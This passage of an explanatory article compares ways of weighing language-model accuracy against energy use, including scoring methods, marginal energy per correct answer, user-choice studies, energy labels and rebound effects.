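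Johnson also used a weighted sum, with 0.4 on cost, 0.4 on energy and 0.2 on quality. The resulting settings cut energy by 45% and cost by 60% while keeping 85% of the original quality. Whether that loss of quality is acceptable depends on the task. The sum also counts some electricity twice, because the price of a query already covers part of it.

### Distance from an ideal point

Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, proposed two ways to grade models from 1 to 5. They tested 22 open models that write or summarise computer code, and looked for a score that is fair to models that are strong on one measure and weak on the other. They think an ordinary average rates such models too high and a harmonic mean rates them too low.

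Their first method, CIRC (Concentric Incremental Rating Circles), imagines an ideal model that is as accurate as the best one tested and uses as little energy as the most frugal. On the rescaled measures, this ideal lies at the point (1, 1), and the distance to it is:

d = √((1 − q)² + (1 − s)²)

The largest possible distance is √2. Five rings of equal width, about 0.28 each, divide this range into grades, and a model in the innermost ring gets a 5. Among the 13 medical models, Llama-3.2-3B is the closest to the ideal at 0.32, so it gets a 4 and no model gets a 5.

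CIRC is awkward at the ends of the scale, because a model that is the most accurate and also uses the most energy always gets a grade of 2. Its q is 1 and its s is 0, so its distance is exactly 1, however much more accurate it is and however little extra energy it uses. *Tug of Watts* graded the 13 models together with versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on medical questions. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy, 81%, and got a 2. Gemma-3-270M also got a 2, with an accuracy of 25%, which is about what guessing would give.

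The second method is OTER (Observation to Expectation Rating). It is based on the idea that people can accept lower accuracy from a model that uses less energy. Mehditabar and colleagues fit a curve to the results of all the models, after removing outliers, to estimate the accuracy to expect at each level of energy use. The score is:

v = actual accuracy ÷ expected accuracy

They then divide the range between the lowest and highest scores into five equal intervals, one for each grade. A simplified version, which fits a straight line to the 13 medical models instead of their curve, again ranks Llama-3.2-3B first. Its rescaled accuracy is 1.66 times what the line predicts, compared with 0.93 times for Qwen3-14B.

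An OTER grade measures whether a model does better than its peers suggest it should. This is useful to a developer looking for good designs, but less useful to a buyer, who could do well with a model of typical efficiency. CIRC and OTER can also contradict each other. On summarising code, Granite-8B-Code was the most accurate of the 22 models and had the second-highest energy use. CIRC gave it a 2, but OTER gave it a 5. On writing programs, Seed-Coder-8B did so much better than the rest that OTER gave the lowest grade to 14 of the other 21.

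### How an irrelevant model changes the result

Both grades and the weighted sum depend on the best and worst values among the models compared, so adding a model that nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks first. This can happen when model X, which scores lower than D and uses five times as much energy, is added to the invented models A, B and D used earlier to explain the Pareto frontier.

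| Model | Quality | Energy per answer | Distance without X | Distance with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 Wh | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 75 | 0.5 Wh | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| D | 82 | 4.0 Wh | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| X | 80 | 20 Wh | | 1.00 |

Without X, model B is closest to the ideal and D scores 2. Adding X raises D's score to 5 and puts it ahead of B, although the quality and energy use of A, B and D haven't changed. X stretches the energy scale, so D's 4 Wh now looks small. Adding X also changes the choice from B to D under a weighted sum with equal weights.

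The medical data contain a real example. Gemma-3-270M and Gemma-3-1B have accuracies of 25% and 27%, and Llama-3.2-1B is more accurate than both while using less energy. Without those two models, the lowest accuracy would have been 41%. Llama-3.1-8B would then have been slightly closer to the ideal than Llama-3.2-3B (a distance of 0.43 against 0.44), and it would also have ranked first with equal weights.

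The grades in *Tug of Watts* also depend on which models are included. The paper scales them over all 26 model versions, which gives Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning a 3. Scaling over only the 13 original models lowers that grade to 2 and raises Qwen3-0.6B's from 3 to 4. The researchers tried other ways of rescaling and found that the leading models stayed near the top, but this does not test the effect of changing the list of models.

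Mehditabar and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their 22 models in turn and regrading the rest. CIRC grades changed by an average of only 0.024 for writing programs and 0.022 for summarising code. But CIRC's scales depend only on the highest and lowest values of two measures, so leaving out a model that sets none of those values cannot change the other models' grades. If four of the 22 models set the ends of the scales, removing one of those four changed grades by about 0.13 on average, or roughly one grade in eight. The researchers acknowledge that grades need recalculating when a new model falls outside the existing range. New models often do, because developers keep raising the best scores.

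Removing dominated models before rescaling partly fixes the problem. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) recommends this order for choosing a language model. In the invented example, it removes X and returns D to its old distance. On the medical data, it leaves the four frontier models, and Llama-3.1-8B ranks first both with equal weights and by distance.

This only partly solves the problem, because the scale still depends on the models that remain. Suppose a new model scored 76% and used 500 Wh. It would belong on the frontier, since no other model scored as high, and 77 Wh would look small by comparison. The choice with equal weights would then move to Qwen3-14B. As Siraj and Barbati put it, a weight expresses how much someone cares about the range of energy use among the models in question, rather than about energy in general.

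One suggestion is to try many weights and report how often each model ranks first. In an invented example with three models on the frontier, one came first for 66% of possible weightings, another for 33%, and the third for less than 1%. From these figures, a buyer can tell whether the exact weights are worth debating. A second ranking method, TOPSIS, measures each model's distance from both the best and the worst values. It agreed with the weighted sum on the top choice for 97% of the weightings.

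Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100% for accuracy and an agreed maximum for energy, would keep the grades from changing when new models arrived. Somebody would still have to choose the energy maximum, and that choice would act as a hidden weight.

### Whether 64% more accuracy is worth 187% more energy

*Tug of Watts* compares the smallest and largest fine-tuned models in each family. In the Qwen3 family, the largest model raised accuracy from 49.5% to 81.0% and energy use from 31 Wh to 89 Wh. The researchers describe this as 64% higher accuracy for 187% more energy and call the improvement "only marginal" by comparison.

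The two percentages have no common unit, so the larger number does not show that the extra energy outweighs the gain in accuracy. No model could have passed this test, because even answering every question correctly would have improved on 49.5% by only 102%. The size of the gain also depends on how one measures it. The same improvement is 129% when measured from the 25% that guessing would give, or a 62% fall in wrong answers.

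A better measure is the marginal energy per additional right answer. This requires the number of questions, and the paper gives two totals, 3,773 in the text and 4,862 in its table of datasets. The gap is exactly the 1,089 MMLU questions, which the text says it includes, so the larger total is more likely to be right. The calculation is then:

extra right answers = (81.0% − 49.5%) × 4,862 ≈ 1,530

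extra energy per extra right answer = 58 Wh ÷ 1,530 ≈ 0.038 Wh

With 3,773 questions, the result would be 0.049 Wh per additional right answer. Either way, at $0.10 per kWh, a dollar of electricity buys more than 200,000 additional right answers, so the larger model looks like a very good bargain.

The same calculation for the original models shows how the price of accuracy rises along the frontier:

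| Step | Extra energy | Extra right answers | Energy per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B | 10 Wh | 981 | 0.010 Wh |
| Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B | 16 Wh | 424 | 0.038 Wh |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-14B | 39 Wh | 250 | 0.156 Wh |

The last step takes 15 times as much energy per right answer as the first. The researchers are right that returns diminish, but the last step may still be worth taking.

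The margins of error matter most for the last step, where the gain is smallest. Qwen3-14B's lead of 5.1 points over Llama-3.1-8B has a 95% margin of about 2.6 points, so the estimated energy per extra right answer ranges from 0.10 to 0.32 Wh. A true difference of zero is implausible because Qwen3-14B leads by 10 and 11 points on the two largest sets, although the average lead would be indistinguishable from zero if the published margins of about 3 points applied to the averages.

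The average understates the gain for the same reason, as those two large sets get only two-ninths of the weight. When right answers are counted set by set, Qwen3-14B has about 390 more, at 0.10 Wh of extra energy each. The number of questions is also uncertain, because the margins published for the largest set, MedMCQA, fit 4,183 questions rather than the 2,000 in the table of datasets. If 4,183 is correct, each additional right answer took even less extra energy.

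### Thresholds and prices

The "good enough" rule picks the model that uses the least energy among those that meet a required quality. At a requirement of 65%, it picks Llama-3.1-8B. At 70%, it picks Qwen3-14B, which uses twice as much energy. Llama-3.1-8B missed 70% by 0.4 points, less than half its standard error, so it might easily have passed on a second set of questions. Conversely, Llama-3.2-3B meets a requirement of 60% by 0.9 points, but its true accuracy may be below 60%. Someone who needs to be confident that a model meets the minimum should require a score a couple of points above it.

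A strict requirement can also be a reason to look beyond the models on the list. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 74.2%, nearly as much as Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning, and used 54 Wh, 30% less than the larger model. Fine-tuning took 1.07 kWh, which the lower energy use would offset after about 47 runs of the test, or some 230,000 questions.

A buyer using the money method needs to know almost nothing beyond the marginal energy. If electricity were the only cost, Zellinger and Thomson's break-even rule would favour Qwen3-14B once a mistake cost more than 0.0016 cents. Adding the harm from emissions, at the German grid's 328 grams of CO₂ per kWh and $200 a tonne, raises this threshold to 0.0026 cents. Even if chips and staff made the running cost a hundred times the electricity cost, the threshold would be below half a cent.

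Setting a price on mistakes is the hard part. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson first estimate about $1,000 per error, but their calculation gives $333. Here, either figure leads to the same choice, as does any other above a fraction of a cent. Zellinger and Thomson recommend checking a range of prices because the best model often stays the same over a wide range.

At $333 per error, the method also shows that none of the 13 models is good enough. Qwen3-14B gets a quarter of the questions wrong, so its errors would cost about $84 per question. The same estimate assumes that doctors get about one diagnosis in a hundred wrong, which would cost $3.33 per diagnosis. The comparison is rough because exam questions are not diagnoses, but a ranking of the 13 models alone would not show whether any of them is good enough.

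A price on mistakes is mathematically equivalent to a weight on accuracy. Unlike the weight w, a price can be checked against facts such as malpractice payments. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain conditions, trying every possible price recovers the whole frontier. A short list of models can fail to meet those conditions. Even with the unrounded figures that put Qwen3-0.6B on the frontier, no price would make it the best choice, because Llama-3.2-3B scores 12 points higher for practically the same energy.

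### Matching the method to the decision

A buyer who can put even a rough price on a mistake should use the money method. For most professional work, this method leads to the most accurate model, so choosing on quality alone is a reasonable shortcut. Choosing on size is not reasonable, because Qwen3-8B uses the second-most energy of the 13 models, yet four others score higher, three of them with less energy.

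A threshold is better when extra quality above a certain level has no value, or when a regulator or a contract sets the minimum. It also suits a buyer who knows what standard the work must meet but cannot say what a failure would cost.

People who publish comparisons don't know what mistakes cost their readers. They can help most by showing the frontier and the marginal energy of each step along it, so that readers can apply their own prices. A single score does help readers search a very long list. In *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, Yang and Adámek (2024) measured 1,200 image-recognition models and introduced an energy efficiency score and a web application for comparing the models on accuracy and energy. CIRC and OTER grades could serve as similar labels on sites that host many models, but they depend too much on which models are compared to decide between two good candidates.

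Dividing energy by successes is the right method when a program can check each result and try again. This is common for AI agents. Siraj and Barbati calculate the energy per completed task as:

energy per completed task = r × L ÷ ρᴸ

Here r is the energy per step, L is the number of steps, and ρ is the chance of getting a step right. A single wrong step spoils the whole attempt, and the formula includes the energy of failed attempts. Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right, and a large one gets 99% right and uses ten times as much energy per step. On a task of 20 steps, the small model succeeds in 36% of attempts and the large one in 82%, so the small model's advantage per completed task shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. The two use equal amounts when:

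L = ln(r_large ÷ r_small) ÷ ln(ρ_large ÷ ρ_small)

The formula gives a crossover at about 56 steps, and on longer tasks the large model uses less energy. Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open-weight models with two artificial tasks: keeping a running total of an order and changing a customer's account. In 72 of the 88 cases where one model overtook another, the predicted crossover fell within the observed range. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion.

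Free retries are not always possible, because an agent may make a payment or send a message that can't be taken back. For such tasks, Siraj and Barbati set a minimum chance of finishing the task and exclude models that fall below it before comparing energy. In one of their invented examples, a customer-service task takes 40 steps. With free retries, the choice is between two mid-sized models, and the one that uses less energy needs 8.1 Wh per completed task. If the task includes a payment, allows only two attempts and must succeed 95% of the time, only the largest model qualifies, at 19.6 Wh.

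## What people choose when they can see the energy

To set weights, thresholds and prices on mistakes, buyers need to know how much energy matters to them. Several research groups have tried to measure this by telling people which answers took more energy and recording what they chose.

### The Generative Energy Arena

In an arena, people type a question, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025) added a second step for people who prefer the larger model's answer. The researchers tell these voters that the other answer used less energy and ask whether they would change their vote "assuming a loss in quality". People judge quality before they hear about energy, so the researchers can count how many change their minds.

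Arriaga and colleagues had no energy figures for closed models, so they paired models from the same family and assumed the larger one used more energy. They paired OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with their mini versions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.5 Haiku, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The site does not show how much more energy the larger model used.

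Users evaluated 694 questions. In the first vote, larger and smaller models won almost equally often, less than 2 points apart. After the energy notice, 46% of the votes for a larger model changed (41% to 52% across model families), and the smaller models won more than 75% of the time. Arriaga and colleagues concluded that larger models are "not worth it in most cases from the user's perspective".

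The 75% depends partly on how they counted ties:

smaller model's final share = its first share + ties + 0.46 × larger model's first share

The researchers counted ties as votes for the smaller model without asking the people who had voted for a tie. This is reasonable, because the model that uses less energy is the better choice when the two are equally good. If 45% of first votes went to each size and 10% were ties, which fits the published results, the smaller model ends with 76% of the votes. It ends with 66% if the ties stay ties.

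### How far the notice explains the result

Most of the voters were students on an open online course about language models, who were assigned to judge five set questions and five of their own. The set questions received 295 votes, so if every student finished the assignment, 59 people cast about 590 of the 694 votes. With 45% of first votes going to larger models, each of the four families would have only about 80 votes that could change. The margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so the differences between families may be chance.

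The set questions were easy requests for an advertising slogan, an explanation of a technical setting, a four-line acrostic, a description of a town and a recipe for given ingredients. A small model can do most of these well, and few voters would notice a wrong fact about a town they had never visited. On the two GPT pairs, voters preferred the smaller model even before they heard about energy. This is the study's most useful finding, because the energy notice could not have caused that preference. It supports using small models for everyday requests but is not evidence about hard mathematics or long agent tasks.

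The 46% is harder to interpret. The site asked only people who had chosen the larger model, so votes could move in only one direction. Someone who thought the two answers nearly equal might change their vote when asked to reconsider for any reason, and the study had no control group to measure this. The question also makes it fairly obvious which answer the researchers hope for. However, the phrase about a loss in quality may have discouraged some voters from switching, by making them expect a worse answer than the one they had just read.

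Voters also didn't know how much more energy the larger model used. If the difference were 1 Wh, the extra electricity would cost a hundredth of a cent. The vote shows that many people prefer to use less energy, but not what they would give up to do so, because they gave up nothing by changing their vote.

### When using less energy costs the user something

In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 chatbot users. While 69% liked the idea of an energy-saving mode, only 39% said they would choose it if it performed worse. The researchers then gave 11 people a chatbot with three modes for five days. Participants used the energy-saving mode for 56% of their 278 prompts, and their estimated energy use was 47% lower than if they had used the most powerful mode for every prompt.

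The most powerful mode handled a quarter of the prompts and used about 89% of the energy. Those prompts would have used nearly half of the energy even if every prompt had run in the same mode, so people evidently kept the most powerful mode for their longer jobs. The trial was small, the participants came from the researchers' own networks, and daily questions about energy may have influenced their behaviour. The energy figures were estimated from token counts.

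In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested people's tolerance for slower responses rather than lower quality. They gave 89 computer science students on an ethics course a chatbot with five "eco modes", each slower than the last. Nearly two-thirds said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly. Students who cared more about the environment were more willing to choose the fastest eco mode, but they too gave up on the slow ones.

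| Study | What the user gives up | Share choosing less energy |
|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and colleagues | Nothing, since they have read both answers | 46% of votes for the larger model |
| Patkar and colleagues, survey | Some performance | 39% of people |
| Patkar and colleagues, trial | Possibly a better answer | 56% of prompts |
| Kim and colleagues, fastest eco mode | Text appears at about half the speed | About 45% of choices |
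| Kim and colleagues, slowest eco mode | Text appears at about a tenth of the speed | Under 5% of choices |

Even these shares may be too high for a real service. Kim and colleagues calculated that their fastest eco mode saved 12 grams of CO₂ per query, but they assumed that their normal mode used four GPUs for one request at a time, which is far from how a busy service runs. Chun and colleagues put the total emissions of OpenAI's median query at 0.15 grams, an eightieth of that saving. The students were therefore responding to much larger savings than a commercial chatbot could offer.

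### Satisfaction beside energy in compar:IA

The French government runs a much larger arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Users vote before the site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. The votes therefore measure satisfaction alone and cannot show whether knowing the energy use would have changed anyone's choice.

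compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* does set the two side by side. The version of 16 June 2026 ranks 112 models by a satisfaction score calculated from the votes. For 76 of them it adds the energy per 1,000 tokens, estimated with EcoLogits from each model's size and design. It leaves out the 36 proprietary models, including eight of the top ten, because their makers do not disclose enough. Among the 76, only five are on the Pareto frontier:

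| Model | Satisfaction score | Estimated energy per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid, 8 billion parameters | 976 | 0.081 Wh |
| Liquid, 24 billion parameters | 1,013 | 0.082 Wh |
| Google, 26 billion parameters | 1,114 | 0.084 Wh |
| Z.ai, 355 billion parameters | 1,119 | 1.892 Wh |
| Mistral, 675 billion parameters | 1,137 | 4.134 Wh |

The Google entry has the same size, design and release date as Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which also did well in Yang and Armour's measurements. The Mistral model scores 23 points higher and uses 49 times as much energy per token. On the usual scale for such scores, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, a 23-point lead means voters would prefer the Mistral answer about 53% of the time. The margins of error on the two models' ranks overlap, so this small lead is uncertain.

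Part of the lead may come from presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French votes and found that longer answers, and those with more bold text and more varied vocabulary, won more often. When they adjusted for formatting, the same Mistral model fell from 3rd place to 24th. They caution that good answers may be longer and better organised, and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better.

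A figure per 1,000 tokens also leaves out the extra energy that longer answers take. The estimates are rough in other ways too. According to the leaderboard page, Llama 3 405B uses ten times as much energy as Z.ai's GLM 4.5, but the figures on the same page differ by a factor of 4.8.

compar:IA's users choose to take part, many of them through schools, and they seldom enter confidential work because the site publishes the prompts. Like the Madrid arena, it is a better guide to everyday questions than to professional tasks.

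### Stars for energy alone

Buyers may see a model's energy efficiency on a label, even though most will never vote in an arena. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced such a label with partners including Salesforce and Cohere, modelled on household appliance labels. The first edition rated 166 models on ten tasks, such as generating text, generating images and summarising. Each model receives one to five stars for a task, with five for the most efficient.

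Hugging Face sorts text generators into three classes by size and rates each class separately, so a five-star model in the largest class can use far more energy than a one-star model in the smallest. Within a class or task, the rating rule divides the range of GPU energy into five equal bands. The documentation also describes a different rule, in which five stars go to the 20% of models that use the least energy. If five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 Wh, equal bands give four of them five stars, while groups of equal size give each model a different rating. Under either rule, a model's stars depend on which other models are in the same edition.

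An energy label works for fridges because two fridges of the same size do the same job, but two language models with the same number of stars may not. The equal-band rule gives five stars to six of the 13 medical models compared earlier, and the accuracy of those six ranges from 25%, about what guessing would achieve, to 61%. Qwen3-14B, the most accurate at 75%, gets one star. A developer could also earn stars by making a model write less, even if its answers got worse. The label is useful to a buyer who has already picked out the models that are good enough and wants the one that uses the least energy.

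The widely reported finding in the December 2025 edition was that reasoning takes 30 times as much energy. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), dated 4 December, gave the figure as 100 times. Fortune's version of the story a day later gave 30, which is probably a correction. The comparison group mixed models that cannot reason with models that had reasoning switched off, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models. When Yang and Armour compared each model only with itself, reasoning took 3.7 times as much energy on average. Neither the 30-times figure nor the star ratings account for the answers that reasoning corrected.

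### Whether efficient choices reduce total energy use

Even if labels and notices persuade people to choose efficient models, total energy use may still rise, because greater efficiency can lead people to use the models more. William Stanley Jevons noticed this effect, now called Jevons' paradox, in 19th-century coal use. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, call such increases in use rebound effects. They note that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although each generation of chips does more work per watt-hour. This does not show that efficiency caused the growth, since sales could have grown for other reasons, such as better models.

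According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound needs an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning that people buy much more when the price falls. If ε is the elasticity (the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price), the effect on total energy is:

new total ÷ old total = (new energy per answer ÷ old) × (old price ÷ new price)^ε

The right value of ε for generative models is uncertain. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on rewarding computers for useful calculations, found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in these models. It cites estimates of about 0.5 and 1.2 for rented cloud servers. The table applies both estimates to a model that halves the energy per answer.

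| What happens to the price | Total energy if ε = 0.5 | Total energy if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 1%, because only the electricity bill shrinks | 50% of before | 51% of before |
| Halves, because the model also needs half the chip time | 71% of before | 115% of before |
| Falls to a sixth | 122% of before | 429% of before |

Electricity is about 2% of what Wickham pays for Kimi K3, so saving electricity alone would hardly change demand. Efficient models usually save chip time too, and their prices can fall faster than their energy use. In Vals AI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost a sixth as much per task as Kimi K3 and used between a quarter and a half of the energy. The bottom row assumes it used half, and total energy use rises even with the lower elasticity. The formula probably overstates the effect of such a large price cut because people have only so many questions to ask, though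 software agents don't have that limit.

The rebound can also happen on a small scale. Patkar and colleagues warn that people who get a poor answer from an efficient model may ask again or switch to a stronger one. They estimate that a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt takes 0.03 Wh in the energy-saving mode and 0.54 Wh in the most powerful one. At those figures, trying the efficient mode once and switching if it fails uses less energy on average than starting with the powerful one, unless the first try fails more than about 94% of the time.

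The main reply to the rebound objection is that predicted rebounds have often not happened. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of soaring computer energy use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because data centres became much more efficient, but they answer that AI need not follow the same path. Masley, in *Jevons’ Paradox*, argues that more energy use in one industry is bad for the climate only if it raises emissions overall. Making solar panels takes energy, and cheaper panels have led people to make many more of them, but each panel prevents more emissions than its manufacture causes. Masley thinks AI will probably also prevent more emissions than it causes, by improving things like power grids and building heating.

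That argument is weaker for generative models. As a reader commented under Masley's essay, most of the growth in electricity use comes from generative AI, while the expected savings come mainly from other kinds of machine learning. Masley also cites a 2021 review of energy efficiency across whole economies, which is more relevant to choosing a model. It found that rebound typically cancels 50–60% of the expected savings, and sometimes all of them. At the typical rate, halving the energy per answer would cut total use by 20–25%.
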